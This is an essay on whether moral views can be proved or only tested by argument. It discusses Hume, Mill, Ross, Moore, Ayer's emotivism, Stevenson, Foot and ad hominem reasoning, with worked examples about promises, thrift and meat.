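# How moral views can be tested by argument when none can be proved

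## What would it take to prove a moral view?

Moral argument is reasoning about what people ought to do and about what is good or bad. People who argue about morals usually behave as though one side could be right, and they expect a bad case to lose. Yet several of the philosophers who thought hardest about moral argument denied that it could ever end in proof. They include David Hume in the eighteenth century, John Stuart Mill, in his own way, in the nineteenth, and A. J. Ayer in the twentieth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* describes Ayer as the leading English representative of logical positivism, a movement whose members counted a statement as meaningful only if it was true by definition or could be tested by observation. All three philosophers went on arguing about morals. Explaining how they could do so consistently takes a little logic and an idea of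 what proof would require.

### Validity, soundness and consistency

In logic an argument is a set of premises from which someone draws a conclusion. Here is a short moral one:

1. One ought to keep one's promises.
2. Anna promised to meet a friend at noon.
3. So Anna ought to meet the friend at noon.

This argument is valid. *Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a valid argument as one whose form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument can still have false premises. In the encyclopedia's example, if all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, then all toasters are time-travel devices. The promise argument becomes invalid when it is reversed. Suppose someone reasons that one ought to keep one's promises, that Anna ought to meet her friend, and that she must therefore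 have promised to. All three statements may be true, but the third does not follow from the others, because Anna might owe her friend the visit for another reason, such as his being ill.

An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true, so a sound argument always has a true conclusion. But an unsound argument may have a true conclusion too. If Anna never promised anything, the argument above is unsound, but she may still have a duty to turn up. Refuting an argument for a moral view therefore does not show that the view is wrong.

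According to *Validity and Soundness*, a University of Colorado handout for logic students, a deductive argument must be sound to prove its conclusion. But soundness is not enough when people disagree. The argument "One ought to keep one's promises; therefore one ought to keep one's promises" is valid, and it is sound if its premise is true, but it gives no one who doubts the conclusion a reason to believe it. Proof in the sense that matters for moral disagreement requires a valid argument from premises that any informed and rational person must accept.

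A set of claims is consistent if all of them could be true together. Someone who accepts premises 1 and 2 but denies 3 holds an inconsistent set. Modus tollens is the pattern of inference "if P, then Q; not Q; therefore not P". The British moral philosopher W. D. Ross gives an example in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* He has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. If one ought to keep every promise, then he ought to keep this one and let the accident happen. But he ought not to let it happen, so it is false that one ought to keep every promise.

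The promise argument and the accident argument are both valid, yet they support opposing conclusions. This is possible because a valid argument shows only that nobody can consistently accept its premises and deny its conclusion. One can either accept the conclusion or give up a premise, and a determined opponent will often choose to give up a premise.

### Where the premises come from

Anna can reject either premise. She might say that she only told her friend she would try to come, which is not a promise. That is mostly a dispute about fact, and a witness or a saved message might settle it. The first premise is harder to defend. Ross's accident is a counterexample to it, and the usual repair is to say that a promise creates a *prima facie* duty, which holds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. An opponent can then ask why promises should have any weight at all.

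Suppose the answer is that keeping promises sustains trust, and that people who trust each other live more happily. The judgement about promises is now a derived judgement, meaning that its defender bases it on a principle (promote happiness) and on factual beliefs about trust. But the opponent can question the principle too. Eventually the defender reaches an ultimate principle, one he does not derive from any other, and has nothing further to offer in its support.

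Mill described the same stopping point in *Utilitarianism* (1863). Medicine is good because it brings health, and music is good partly because it gives pleasure, but Mill asked how anyone could prove that health or pleasure is good. To prove a thing good is to show that it leads to something people already admit to be good without proof. Later in the book, Mill conceded that the first premises of knowledge can't be proved by reasoning either, so ethics is not unusual in having unproved starting points. But those premises concern matters of fact, for which people can appeal to their senses and their inner consciousness. It is much less obvious what they could appeal to for claims about what is good as an end.

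### From "is" to "ought"

One way to stop the questions would be to derive the moral conclusion solely from facts that no reasonable person disputes. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1738), Hume complained that writers on morals constantly moved from facts to moral conclusions without noticing. An author proves the existence of God or makes observations about human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then switches without notice to using "ought" in every sentence. Hume thought that "ought" expressed a new relation and that the author owed his readers a reason for introducing it. To Hume, it seemed "altogether inconceivable" how this relation could be deduced from others of an entirely different kind.

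Anna's case shows the gap. She said she would go, her friend believed her, he is now waiting, and he will be disappointed if she stays away. No number of such facts implies that she ought to go. That conclusion follows if we add that people ought not to disappoint those who rely on their word, but this is another moral premise, and the opponent can question it like the last one.

Logicians have had to phrase the rule carefully. From "Anna spoke those words" one can validly infer "either Anna spoke those words or she ought to give away all she owns", which contains an "ought". That conclusion gives Anna no guidance, though, because its first half already makes it true. The useful version of Hume's point is that facts alone never yield a moral conclusion anyone could act on.

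Hume added the remark about "ought" at the end of a longer argument. He held that the understanding can only compare ideas, as in geometry, and infer matters of fact. If reason discovers vice, then vice must be either a relation between things or a fact about them. Against the first possibility, he gave the example of an oak whose seedling overtops and kills it. The sapling stands in the same relation to the oak as a child who murders a parent does to that parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. Against the second, he told his readers to examine a wilful murder from every side. They will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but they will not find the vice until they look into themselves and notice a feeling of disapproval.

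Hume's comparison between a sapling that destroys its parent oak and a person who murders a parent is less decisive than he believed. He foresaw the objection that a sapling has no will, and answered that the murderer's will only causes the same relations that hold between the trees. But an opponent may say that the relevant relation is betrayal, and that a tree cannot betray. Hume's demand for a demonstration survives this objection. Certain philosophers had promised that ethics could be as certain as geometry or algebra, and Hume pointed out that none of them had advanced a single step towards showing it.

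The American philosopher John Searle took up the challenge in 1964 in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*. He began with the plain fact that Jones uttered the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." Under suitable conditions, anyone who utters those words has promised. Anyone who promises places himself under an obligation, so Jones is under an obligation and, other things being equal, ought to pay.

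Objections to this derivation target different steps. Sikora (1975) agreed that a promise logically entails a *prima facie* obligation but denied that anyone can establish on purely factual grounds that a person has promised. Searle himself considered the objection that an anthropologist could go through every step without endorsing the custom, meaning only that Jones did what these people call promising and that, according to them, he ought to pay.

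Even if Searle's derivation is sound, it does not show how to prove an ultimate moral principle. It applies only to duties that people take on by speaking. The duty not to torture a stranger does not arise from anything anyone has said, so it cannot be derived this way.

### Self-evidence and definition

Intuitionists accept that the chain of reasons ends, but say that it ends in knowledge. On their view, some moral principles are self-evident, and asking for a proof of them is a mistake. Ross, quoted in a lecture in the Gifford Archives, said it is evident "without any need of proof" that an act which fulfils a promise is *prima facie* right. He thought this was evident only to people who had reached sufficient mental maturity and given the proposition enough attention. UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* describes an older rationalist who granted that good and evil are hard to tell apart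 in some cases, but held that the difference is undeniable in flagrant ones.

Intuitionism is a respectable position, and if every proof has to start somewhere, it is no fatal objection that the intuitionist starts from principles he finds self-evident. But two people may start from different principles. Ross finds it self-evident that we have a duty to keep promises. A utilitarian, who holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, finds it self-evident that only happiness matters in the end, and explains promises as a means to it. Both have reflected at length and are certain. Each can say that the other has not attended properly, but neither has a further premise that the other must accept. Mill complained that the intuitive school of his own day insisted there was a science of morals but seldom tried to list its first principles, let alone say which takes precedence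 when two conflict. Even if a principle is self-evident and its defender knows it, he cannot prove it to someone who finds a different principle self-evident.

Naturalists instead deny that there is a gap. If goodness is a natural quality, such as being pleasant or helping a species to survive, then calling something good states a fact, which people can investigate as they do other facts. The best-known argument against this is G. E. Moore's, which Prior (1949) sets out in *Logic and the Basis of Ethics* before narrowing what it can establish. If "good" meant the same as "pleasant", then "what is pleasant is good" would be no more informative than "what is pleasant is pleasant". But it is plainly more informative, even to those who believe it, so Moore concluded that the two words stand for different qualities.

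Prior opposed naturalism, but he thought Moore's argument failed to refute it. He thought it exposed an inconsistency only in some naturalists, who define goodness as pleasantness and then present "pleasure is good" as a discovery. A naturalist who accepts that this statement is empty avoids the objection. The entry *Emotive Theory of Ethics* records a second reply, that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. For example, "water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning, but chemists discovered that they name the same substance.

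So naturalism is not refuted, but it does not provide a proof either. One naturalist identifies goodness with pleasure and another with survival. Both accept the same facts about pleasure and survival, but those facts do not settle which identification is correct. Prior himself concluded that logic alone cannot decide between naturalists and their opponents, and that some of his allies had obscured their position by claiming that it could.

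### Beliefs and attitudes

The discussion so far has assumed that moral statements are the kind of thing one might prove, but philosophers disagree about that too. Cognitivism is the view that moral judgements state beliefs and can be true or false. It does not imply that any of them are true, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* counts even a philosopher who thinks every moral statement is false as a cognitivist.

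Non-cognitivism is the view that moral judgements express attitudes or prescriptions and do not state facts. The important word is "express". A man who says "I dislike this play" reports his dislike, and his report is false if he is secretly enjoying himself. A man who hisses at the play shows the same dislike without reporting anything, and no one could call a hiss false. Non-cognitivists think that moral judgements are in this respect more like hissing. (Hume's account is hard to place here. He wrote that in calling an action vicious one means only that one has a feeling of blame towards it, which, read literally, is a report.)

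Ayer and the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson held a form of non-cognitivism called emotivism, on which moral judgements express feelings or attitudes and serve to arouse them in others. To tell Anna that it was wrong to stay away is, roughly, to boo her for it and invite others to join in. The theory is attractive partly because it explains why people who judge an act wrong are usually disinclined to do it, as Smith (1998) pointed out in *Emotivism*. But he thought it had trouble accounting for rational argument. If moral judgements are neither true nor false, then no argument with a moral premise is sound in the sense defined above, and emotivists must explain how one moral judgement could contradict another. Cognitivists avoid that difficulty, but this does not give them a proof, since a judgement can be true without anyone being able to demonstrate it to a doubter.

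### Short of proof

Mill thought that ultimate ends can't be directly proved, but he denied that people must therefore choose them by "blind impulse, or arbitrary choice". He wrote that considerations can still lead the intellect to give or withhold its assent, and he called this equivalent to proof in a larger sense of the word. "Equivalent" is too strong, because a consideration may persuade one informed and rational person and not another, which can't happen with a strict proof. But Mill was right that there are many degrees of support between strict proof and arbitrary choice.

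Mill argued that just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Each person desires his own happiness, so each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. This argument goes wrong, and the standard objection is that "visible" means *able* to be seen, whereas "desirable", in the sense Mill needs, means *worthy* of desire, and people desire many things that are not worth desiring. The last step also gives no one a reason to care about the happiness of others. Still, Mill's procedure has some merit. He said that if people did not already acknowledge happiness as an end, nothing could ever convince them that it was one, so he began from what his readers already wanted.

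An arguer who has no proof can begin in the same place, with what the opponent already holds, or can check the facts and reasoning by which the opponent got from a principle to a verdict. Five tests are available:

- Ad hominem argument: reasoning from premises the opponent accepts, whether or not the arguer accepts them. In this sense it is not a personal attack.
- Inconsistency: showing that the opponent's judgements cannot all stand together.
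- False fact: correcting a factual belief on which a derived judgement depends.
- Faulty inference: showing that the judgement does not follow from the principle and the facts, even if both are granted.
- Unacceptable consequence: drawing from a principle a result that its holder cannot accept, and so giving him a reason, by modus tollens, to abandon or amend it.

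## What did Ayer think moral argument could achieve?

Ayer gave his best-known account of moral argument in 1936, in chapter 6 of *Language, Truth and Logic*. He mainly wanted to defend the positivist theory of meaning against the objection that value judgements seem meaningful although no observation confirms them. His answer was emotivism, the view that moral words express feelings and add nothing to the facts stated. On this view, someone who tells a thief "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that the thief stole the money. The word "wrongly" expresses disapproval, as a tone of horror would. The general sentence "Stealing money is wrong" therefore states nothing.

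Ayer distinguished his own view from what he called subjectivism, the view that a moral judgement reports a feeling, either the speaker's or that of people in general. He rejected subjectivism because a man can say without contradicting himself that he sometimes approves of what is wrong, which he could not do if "wrong" meant "disapproved of by me". He rejected utilitarian definitions on similar grounds, since one can say without contradiction that the act that would cause the most happiness is sometimes wrong.

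### Moore's objection

Moore had an argument against subjectivism that threatened Ayer's theory too. Suppose one man says thrift is a virtue and another says it is a vice. According to the subjectivist, the first man is reporting that he approves of thrift and the second that he does not. Both reports may be true, so the men are not in dispute. But Moore thought it obvious that people do dispute questions of value, and he concluded that this form of subjectivism was false.

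Ayer admitted that his own theory, emotivism, had the same consequence. If neither man's sentence expresses a proposition, the two sentences cannot express incompatible propositions. He responded by claiming that "one really never does dispute about questions of value".

Ayer knew that this sounded paradoxical, and he defended it by describing what people do when they argue. They try to show that an opponent has misunderstood the situation, not that he has the wrong feeling about a situation he has understood correctly. The opponent may have mistaken the agent's motive, the effects of the action, or the effects that the agent could have expected given what the agent knew. Or he may have overlooked some special circumstance.

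Suppose two sisters quarrel about their brother, who took forty pounds from their mother's purse. One condemns him. The other replies that he used the money to pay their mother's overdue gas bill, that she would otherwise have lost her heating, that he could not have known she was keeping the money for the rent, and that he could not ask her because she was in hospital. All four replies are factual, and they correspond roughly to Ayer's four kinds of mistake. He added that people also argue more generally, about the effects that a type of action tends to have or the qualities that people usually show in performing it. A dispute about thrift would probably be of this kind, with one man saying that savers are secure in old age and the other that they grow mean.

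Much moral argument does look like this, but Ayer's conclusion does not follow. The facts people cite in an argument need not be what the argument is about. A couple deciding whether to move to the coast will argue about rents, trains and schools. They may come to agree on all of these and still disagree about whether to move.

Stevenson's version of emotivism allows for such cases. Satris explains in *Reasons and persuasion* that Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. The couple disagree in attitude, because one favours the move and the other opposes it, whatever they believe about the trains. An emotivist who draws this distinction can tell Moore that the two men really are disputing about thrift, since their attitudes are opposed and each wants to change the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to both Ayer and Stevenson the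 claim that moral disagreements are either disputes about non-moral facts or not genuine disagreements. This fits what Ayer wrote in 1936 but fits Stevenson badly. Stevenson's answer to Moore is also better than Ayer's, because it allows a moral dispute to continue after both sides agree on the facts.

Moore might still object that he wanted the two men to contradict each other, and that opposed attitudes are not contradictory propositions. It is difficult to say whether attitudes can be inconsistent in some other way, and much later work on emotivism concerns this question.

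### From a principle to a verdict

In the same chapter Ayer described a way of arguing that relies on logic as well as fact. If an opponent disapproves of every act of a certain type, one may get him to condemn a particular act by showing that it belongs to that type, since he must condemn it to be consistent with his principles. Ayer ended by challenging anyone who doubted him to construct even an imaginary argument about value that did not reduce to an argument about logic or empirical fact. He was confident that nobody would succeed.

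The demand for consistency has some force because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Ayer took moral judgements to express attitudes towards classes of acts. Someone who condemns a theft because it is a theft has in effect condemned other thefts too. But the method is harder to use than Ayer suggested. He said that whether an act belongs to a given type is a plain question of fact, which is right for "taking money without the owner's consent" but less clear for "cheating". Suppose a landlord who disapproves of all cheating keeps a tenant's deposit because of one small stain on the carpet. He and the tenant may agree about the stain, the lease and the cost of cleaning, and still disagree about whether this was cheating, because calling it cheating already condemns it. The tenant could describe the act in neutral terms instead, but then the landlord may say that he never disapproved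 of acts of that type.

The argument can also lead an opponent to give up his principle. He may disapprove of a type of act and agree that a particular act belongs to it, yet find that he cannot disapprove of that act. He can then restore consistency by giving up the principle. In 1936 Ayer considered only the opponent who keeps his principle and changes his view of the act. He thought we can only praise or condemn principles themselves in the light of our feelings. Yet someone who gives up a principle because he cannot accept what it implies has responded to an argument that used only logic and fact. So Ayer could have used the test of unacceptable consequences, although he did not develop it.

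Suppose someone who has always praised thrift hears of an imaginary miser who lets his children go cold to save money on coal, and he withdraws his claim that thrift is always a virtue. Nobody has corrected him about a fact, since the miser does not exist. Logic did not force him to withdraw the claim either, because he could have praised the miser. He withdrew it because of his own reaction to the case. Ayer could reply that the argument consists of a valid inference and that the reaction is a feeling, not a step in the argument. I think this reply succeeds, so the example does not meet Ayer's challenge, but the reply also shows how much an argument limited to logic and fact can do.

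### When the other person has different values

Ayer thought that appeals to fact and consistency usually work, because the people we argue with generally share our moral education and social order. Once they agree with us about the facts, they tend to share our attitude. But an opponent with a different moral upbringing may accept every fact and still disagree. At that point, Ayer said, we give up arguing and "resort to mere abuse". We say that the man has a distorted or undeveloped moral sense, which means only that his values differ from ours. We feel that ours are superior, but we have no argument for this because it is itself a judgement of value.

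This passage combines a claim about logic with a claim about behaviour. The logical claim is that no argument can show one system of values to be better than another without presupposing some values. Hume's point about "is" and "ought" supports this claim, which one can accept without being an emotivist. The claim about behaviour is much weaker. People whose arguments have failed do sometimes turn to abuse, but they also bargain, vote or avoid each other. Ayer also offered no evidence that agreement on the facts usually brings agreement in attitude, though this may have been true of the people he argued with in the 1930s.

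It can also be hard in practice to tell when further argument can't settle a dispute. Two people may quarrel for years about capital punishment, convinced that their ultimate values differ, before they discover that they disagree about how often courts convict the innocent. Ayer's account gives them good reason to look for factual disagreements like this one, but no way to know whether they have found them all.

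### What changed after 1936

Ayer kept his emotivism longer than the positivist theory of meaning it seemed to come from. In the 1946 introduction to the second edition of *Language, Truth and Logic*, he said he would remain an emotivist even if his positivism failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he could do so because he thought moral judgements are unverifiable because they state no facts, not the other way round. He later added that moral judgements have a prescriptive element, so a speaker who condemns cruelty also encourages others to share his attitude and act on it.

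Ayer softened his wording in his 1949 essay *On the Analysis of Moral Judgements*. He conceded that it was "in an obvious sense incorrect" to deny that ethical statements are statements, since people who call them statements are using English properly, though he still wished to deny it. The concession removes some of the paradox, because a man who says "It isn't true that thrift is a virtue" is no longer misusing the word "true", but it does not give the two men in Moore's example a fact to disagree about.

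In *The Central Questions of Philosophy* (1973), Ayer based moral obligation solely on our decision to follow a particular moral policy. Consistency is easier to understand in a policy than in a feeling, because a person can state a policy, apply it to new cases and notice that he is breaking it, whereas it is not obvious what breaking a feeling would mean.

Ayer's last major statement on the subject was "Are There Objective Values?" (1984). Wiggins (2010) notes that Ayer there relaxed his 1936 rule that ethical philosophy should only analyse ethical terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ayer was by then tempted to think that J. L. Mackie's error theory was closer to the truth. Mackie was a cognitivist who thought that moral judgements are false because there are no moral facts. *Subjectivism and Toleration*, however, describes Ayer's ethics as non-cognitivist throughout.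 The two accounts are compatible if Ayer was attracted to Mackie's theory without quite adopting it.

Ayer could have adopted Mackie's theory of moral language without changing his view of what moral argument can achieve. If Mackie is right, the two men do contradict each other about thrift, and ordinary logic applies to what they say. But on his view no premise that attributes virtue or vice to anything is true, so no argument from such a premise is sound. An error theorist can still expose false beliefs and inconsistencies, but still cannot prove an ultimate principle.

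### Ayer's own arguments

One can learn at least as much about Ayer's view from how he argued. In his lecture *Philosophy and Politics*, Ayer (1969) asked why anyone should obey the government. He went through about a dozen answers, which he attributed to Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Marx and others, and rejected most of them. He used all five tests, though without naming them.

Ayer found a faulty inference in the argument that we ought to obey because God wants us to. Even if God existed and we knew what he wanted, we would still need the further premise that we ought to do what God wants. A believer may say that we should obey because what God ordains is right, and Ayer thought this a perfectly respectable reason. But the believer then relies on a standard of right and wrong that is independent of God's will. Ayer added that people who praise God for being good must have such a standard, since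 they do not mean merely that God is what he is, which would be equally true of the devil.

Ayer's example of a moral judgement that rested on a false belief was the nineteenth-century Liberal party's opposition to welfare legislation. The Liberals sincerely wanted people to be happy, Ayer said, but they opposed welfare because they believed Malthus, who held that population always rises to the limit of the food supply. If so, any rise in the general standard of living will lead people to have more children until most of them are back at subsistence, and welfare schemes are a waste of money. Ayer thought the prosperity of the United States was the most convincing counterexample, at least for the richer Western countries, though he was less sure that Malthus was wrong about the world as a whole. The Liberals' opposition to welfare was a derived judgement, so correcting their belief about population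 would remove their reason for it without changing their utilitarianism.

As Ayer read him, Marx held that we ought to side with the working class because its victory is inevitable. Ayer argued that the claim of inevitability conflicts with the claim about what we ought to do. If we cannot help working for the victory, there is no point in telling us that we ought to. If we do have a choice, we can also choose to delay the victory or mitigate its worse features, and anyone who thinks it would be a bad thing has a reason to do so. A Marxist could reply that the victory would be good as well as inevitable, but he would then have to defend that as a moral premise.

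Some philosophers hold, with Rousseau and Kant, that freedom consists in obeying a law one imposes on oneself. Ayer saw no good reason to accept this conception of freedom, but he argued from it ad hominem, because his opponents accepted it. It implies that nobody can freely do what he believes to be wrong. Ayer remarked that this consequence was quite alien to the spirit of Kantian morality, and that defenders of the conception therefore tended to overlook it.

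The lecture also contains an ad hominem argument that fails. The chairman of a tribunal tells a conscientious objector that his country has done a good deal for him, that he has taken advantage of it, and that he should now do his bit. Ayer called this a good debating point, which might make the man uncomfortable. It would be more than that if the objector agreed that by accepting the benefits he had tacitly promised to fight. But he does not agree, and can answer that he never made such a promise.

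The theory behind the chairman's remark is that anyone who enjoys the benefits of a society tacitly promises to meet its demands. Ayer objected that this has consequences few people would accept. He imagined a revolutionary whom the police have tortured for his political opinions, and who is told that the same police have directed the traffic for him and protected his property from burglars. "Does anyone seriously think that these considerations should deter him?" Ayer asked. By his own account, he had no further argument to give. The example persuades readers who already feel that the revolutionary owes his torturers nothing, but a determined believer in tacit promises could answer yes to Ayer's question.

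Ayer treated his own view in the same way. He thought utilitarianism was the best single answer, at that level of generality, to what laws and institutions a society should have. But he had often believed that the government was not acting in the general interest, and he had never felt that this justified fiddling his income tax returns. A utilitarian could reply that civil disobedience usually does more harm than the policy it opposes, but Ayer found it rather artificial to suppose that each citizen works out his obligations by such a calculation. He also thought it might be reasonable to prefer a slightly less well-run society in which people had more say, even if they would be more contented in a better-run one, so long as the difference in happiness was not very great. His feelings about particular cases thus led him to hold utilitarianism only in a qualified form, whereas in 1936 he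 had written as though feelings could only lead people to applaud or condemn a principle.

After refuting other accounts of political obligation, Ayer concluded that the traditional grounds for it are "persuasive in Professor Stevenson's sense". In his view, Hobbes was really advocating strong government, Locke the protection of property and an accountable executive, and Rousseau small states with town meetings. If this is right, Ayer's refutations show less than they seem to. Locke may have been wrong to think that citizens have made a contract but still right to want an accountable executive. Ayer removed one argument for Locke's proposal, and its supporters can look for another.

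### Are there other ways to argue?

Ayer did not set out the five tests as a list in either the chapter or the lecture, and the list may omit some ways of arguing about morals. One candidate is showing that a policy is impractical. Ayer pointed out that most Labour party supporters saw nationalisation as a means to prosperity and equality, so they could give it up without sacrificing any principle if they found a better means. Arguments about means do not seem to need a separate test, because showing these supporters that nationalisation does not work would correct a false belief, and showing them that it works only with side effects they would hate would draw an unacceptable consequence.

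Moral argument might also clarify what people disagree about. Ayer observed that the Russians used their word for "democracy" in a different sense from the English, and that this reflected a different idea of what is important for a society. He thought that analysing the word could not resolve the disagreement but might help clarify it. Such clarification does not refute anyone, but every test on the list depends on it, since one cannot find an inconsistency in someone's principles without knowing what they are.

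In 1917, when patriotic professors were using the authority of their subjects to support their political opinions, the German sociologist Max Weber considered the limits of such discussion in an essay on ethical neutrality (translated in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*). Knoll takes Weber's general claim to be that values can have no ultimate rational, philosophical or scientific grounding, and traces Weber's belief in a clash of irreconcilable values to Nietzsche. Weber therefore reached much the same conclusion as Ayer about the limits of moral argument, nearly twenty years earlier and by different reasoning. This is some evidence that those limits do not depend on Ayer's theory of what moral sentences mean.

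Stevenson went further and considered what people can do once argument reaches its limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he concluded in *Ethics and Language* (1944) that some ethical disputes may be rationally irresolvable, in which case only nonrational methods could resolve them. One such method is a rousing speech. Another is the persuasive definition, which he discussed in a 1938 article. If a politician says that "true democracy" means rule by the party that best understands the people's interests, he keeps the word's favourable associations but changes its meaning. These methods can change attitudes, but they don't test moral views. A gifted speaker can talk people out of a good view as well as a bad one, so his success is no evidence against the view they gave up.

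A stronger candidate for a sixth test is whether an attitude survives close attention to its object. It comes from Ayer's remarks on aesthetics. He said that a critic calls attention to features of a work and expresses his feelings about them, in the hope that we will come to share his attitude. People do this in moral argument too. A man who defends factory farming may already know how large the cages are. If he visits a farm and changes his mind, he need not have corrected a false belief or discovered an inconsistency, because he may only have attended to something he already knew. Ayer's list of mistakes includes overlooking special circumstances, which comes close to this, but the man had not overlooked the cages. An attitude that lasts only while its holder avoids thinking about its object does seem to be in a worse position than one that passes this test. But attention can also mislead.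 A surgeon who thinks too vividly about the incision may lose his nerve, and he would be wrong to conclude that he should not operate.

### Reasons and causes

The American philosopher Brand Blanshard doubted that emotivists were entitled to say that facts give people reasons to change their moral views, because he thought emotivism turned reasons into mere causes of attitudes. He contrasted it with Hume's position that we use reason to infer an action's consequences and that the moral judgement that follows is itself true or false. Suppose a woman condemns her neighbour because of a letter that, unknown to her, someone has forged. According to Ayer, her belief about the letter is false, but her condemnation is not false. The letter caused her to disapprove, and news of the forgery may cause her to stop. If the news is only a cause, a pill that made her feel more kindly towards her neighbour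 would do just as well.

An emotivist can answer this with Ayer's own account of principles. Suppose the letter describes the neighbour robbing his employer, and the woman disapproves of all robbery. If she takes the pill, she will still believe that he is a robber and still disapprove of robbery, so her new attitude towards him will not fit her principle. If she learns about the forgery, her new attitude will fit, because the news bears on whether he did the kind of thing she condemns. This relation between the fact and her principle is logical, and it would hold even if she were too stubborn to change her mind. So an emotivist can distinguish a reason from a mere cause wherever a person already has a principle to which the fact is relevant.

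A person cannot defend a moral principle in the same way that he defends a judgement resting on it. The British philosopher Philippa Foot pressed this point in *Moral Arguments* (1958) against the view of moral argument then generally accepted. On that view, people must give reasons for their moral judgements, but nobody need accept those reasons unless he already holds certain moral views. If he doesn't, the argument breaks down, and the remaining opposition merely expresses attitude and will. Foot was not reassured by the suggestion that a judgement is "well founded" if the person making it has considered all the relevant facts, because someone else may consider the same facts and reach the opposite conclusion.

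An emotivist has to accept most of this description. He can reply that his critics are no better placed in practice, since someone who believes that cruelty is a reason for disapproval, whatever anybody feels about it, still has no premise that would convince a person who denies it. This is true, but it does not quite answer Foot, because a person may have a reason that he refuses to recognise, just as a patient may have a reason to take a medicine he does not believe in. The emotivist can also say that a man who is indifferent to cruelty is ignoring a good reason. By his own theory, though, he is then expressing his attitude towards such men, whereas a critic like Blanshard wanted to say that the indifferent man is mistaken.

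## What does an ad hominem argument show?

Dismissing a woman's case for higher wages because she drinks is ad hominem only in the modern sense of a personal attack. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke described the older method of pressing a man "with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions", and remarked that it already had its Latin name. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* reports that Galileo also used the phrase, for arguments from premises that an opponent accepted and the arguer did not. Isaac Watts, the hymn writer, who also wrote on logic, said that the opponent's principles could be true or false, and that St Paul often argued in this way.

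Locke did not think highly of ad hominem arguments. He pointed out that if you show I am wrong, it does not follow that you are right. Two people can hold incompatible views that are both false, and the one who argues better can then refute the other without being any closer to the truth.

The British philosopher Peter Geach defended ad hominem arguments in his textbook *Reason and Argument* (1976). If the arguer has reasoned fairly, he has shown that his opponent's beliefs are inconsistent, and the opponent must change at least one of them. Geach thought this did the opponent an unwelcome service. He also thought such arguments have a bad reputation because people dislike facing their inconsistencies.

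Locke and Geach do not really disagree. In a stock example from logic textbooks, a critic calls a hunter cruel for killing animals for amusement, and the hunter asks why the critic eats beef. Suppose the critic's reason was that nobody should kill animals for pleasure, and he eats beef only because he likes it. He must find a relevant difference between the two cases or change his mind about one of them. But he could change his mind about beef and give it up, so the hunter has not shown that hunting is acceptable. Richard Whately, in *Elements of Logic* (1826), held that such an argument is a fallacy only when the arguer treats a conclusion that binds his opponent as though he had proved it to everyone.

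### Hypocrisy

The hunter may instead mean that his critic is a hypocrite, which is a different charge, although the two are easy to confuse. *Ad hominem*, an encyclopedia entry on the term, traces the strategy to Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which recommends looking for contradictions in an opponent's dates, acts or words. A man's views are inconsistent if two things he says contradict each other, but they may be consistent even if he acts against them.

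Suppose a town councillor campaigns against dumping rubbish in the river, and a neighbour photographs him tipping an old sofa into it. The photograph doesn't show that dumping is acceptable. The reasons against dumping are that it harms fish and makes flooding worse, and his sofa adds slightly to both problems. If his principle is right, he acted wrongly, as does everyone else who dumps rubbish.

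The councillor's beliefs may be consistent. If he says "I shouldn't have done it", he has acted against his principle but has not contradicted it. If he says there was nothing wrong with it, his views are inconsistent unless he can point to a relevant difference between his sofa and other people's. So a critic who wants to argue ad hominem in Locke's sense needs the councillor's own judgement of what he did, as well as the photograph.

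A speaker's conduct can still matter as evidence. LSE's *You Would Say That* reports the argument that we should be more cautious about the premises of people who recommend one thing and do another. *The Social Epistemology of Argument* claims more narrowly that an arguer's personal qualities are relevant when we depend on his authority or testimony in deciding whether to accept his premises. If the councillor is an engineer, and his neighbours have taken his word for it that sofas cause floods, the photograph gives them some reason to wonder whether he believes it. It gives a neighbour who has seen a sofa blocking a culvert no reason to doubt the claim, because she wasn't relying on his word.

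Hypocrisy might also be evidence that a principle is too demanding. If everyone who preached giving away all one's savings turned out to have kept some, we might suspect that people cannot live by that rule. But one lapse is very weak evidence of this, since people often break rules that are easy to keep.

### Four beliefs about meat

An example with more steps makes it easier to see what an inconsistency does and does not establish. Imagine a man who believes all of the following:

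1. It is wrong to cause great suffering for the sake of a minor pleasure.
2. Factory farming causes great suffering for the sake of a minor pleasure.
3. If factory farming is wrong, anyone who buys its meat shares in the wrong and so acts wrongly too.
4. It is permissible to buy factory-farmed meat.

His principle about suffering and his belief about farms together imply that factory farming is wrong. Given his view about buyers, it follows that buying the meat is wrong. But he also believes that buying it is permissible, so at least one of his four beliefs is false.

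A vegetarian will say that the man should give up his belief that buying the meat is permissible. But any three of the four beliefs are consistent, and together they imply that the fourth is false. A butcher can therefore use the same inconsistency to argue that, since buying the meat is obviously permissible, something must be wrong with the principle about suffering. His argument is as valid as the vegetarian's. To choose between the two arguments, the man has to consider what he would lose by giving up each belief.

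He might restrict the principle to human suffering. That removes the inconsistency, but it also removes his reason for objecting to dogfights, or to a boy who sets fire to a cat because he enjoys the noise. If he still wants to condemn the boy, he needs another principle that covers cats but not pigs. He could instead say that animal suffering matters, but less than human suffering. He would then have to say how much less, and his answer would have to excuse the farm without also excusing the boy.

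Alternatively, he might question his belief about factory farms. Perhaps the animals suffer less than he supposed, or the benefit is more than a minor pleasure. The second reply may well be correct for a poor family with few other sources of protein, but a man who lives next to a well-stocked supermarket can't rely on it. If he says that the animals hardly suffer, other people can check his claim about pigs and hens, and he may have to return to the argument when they do.

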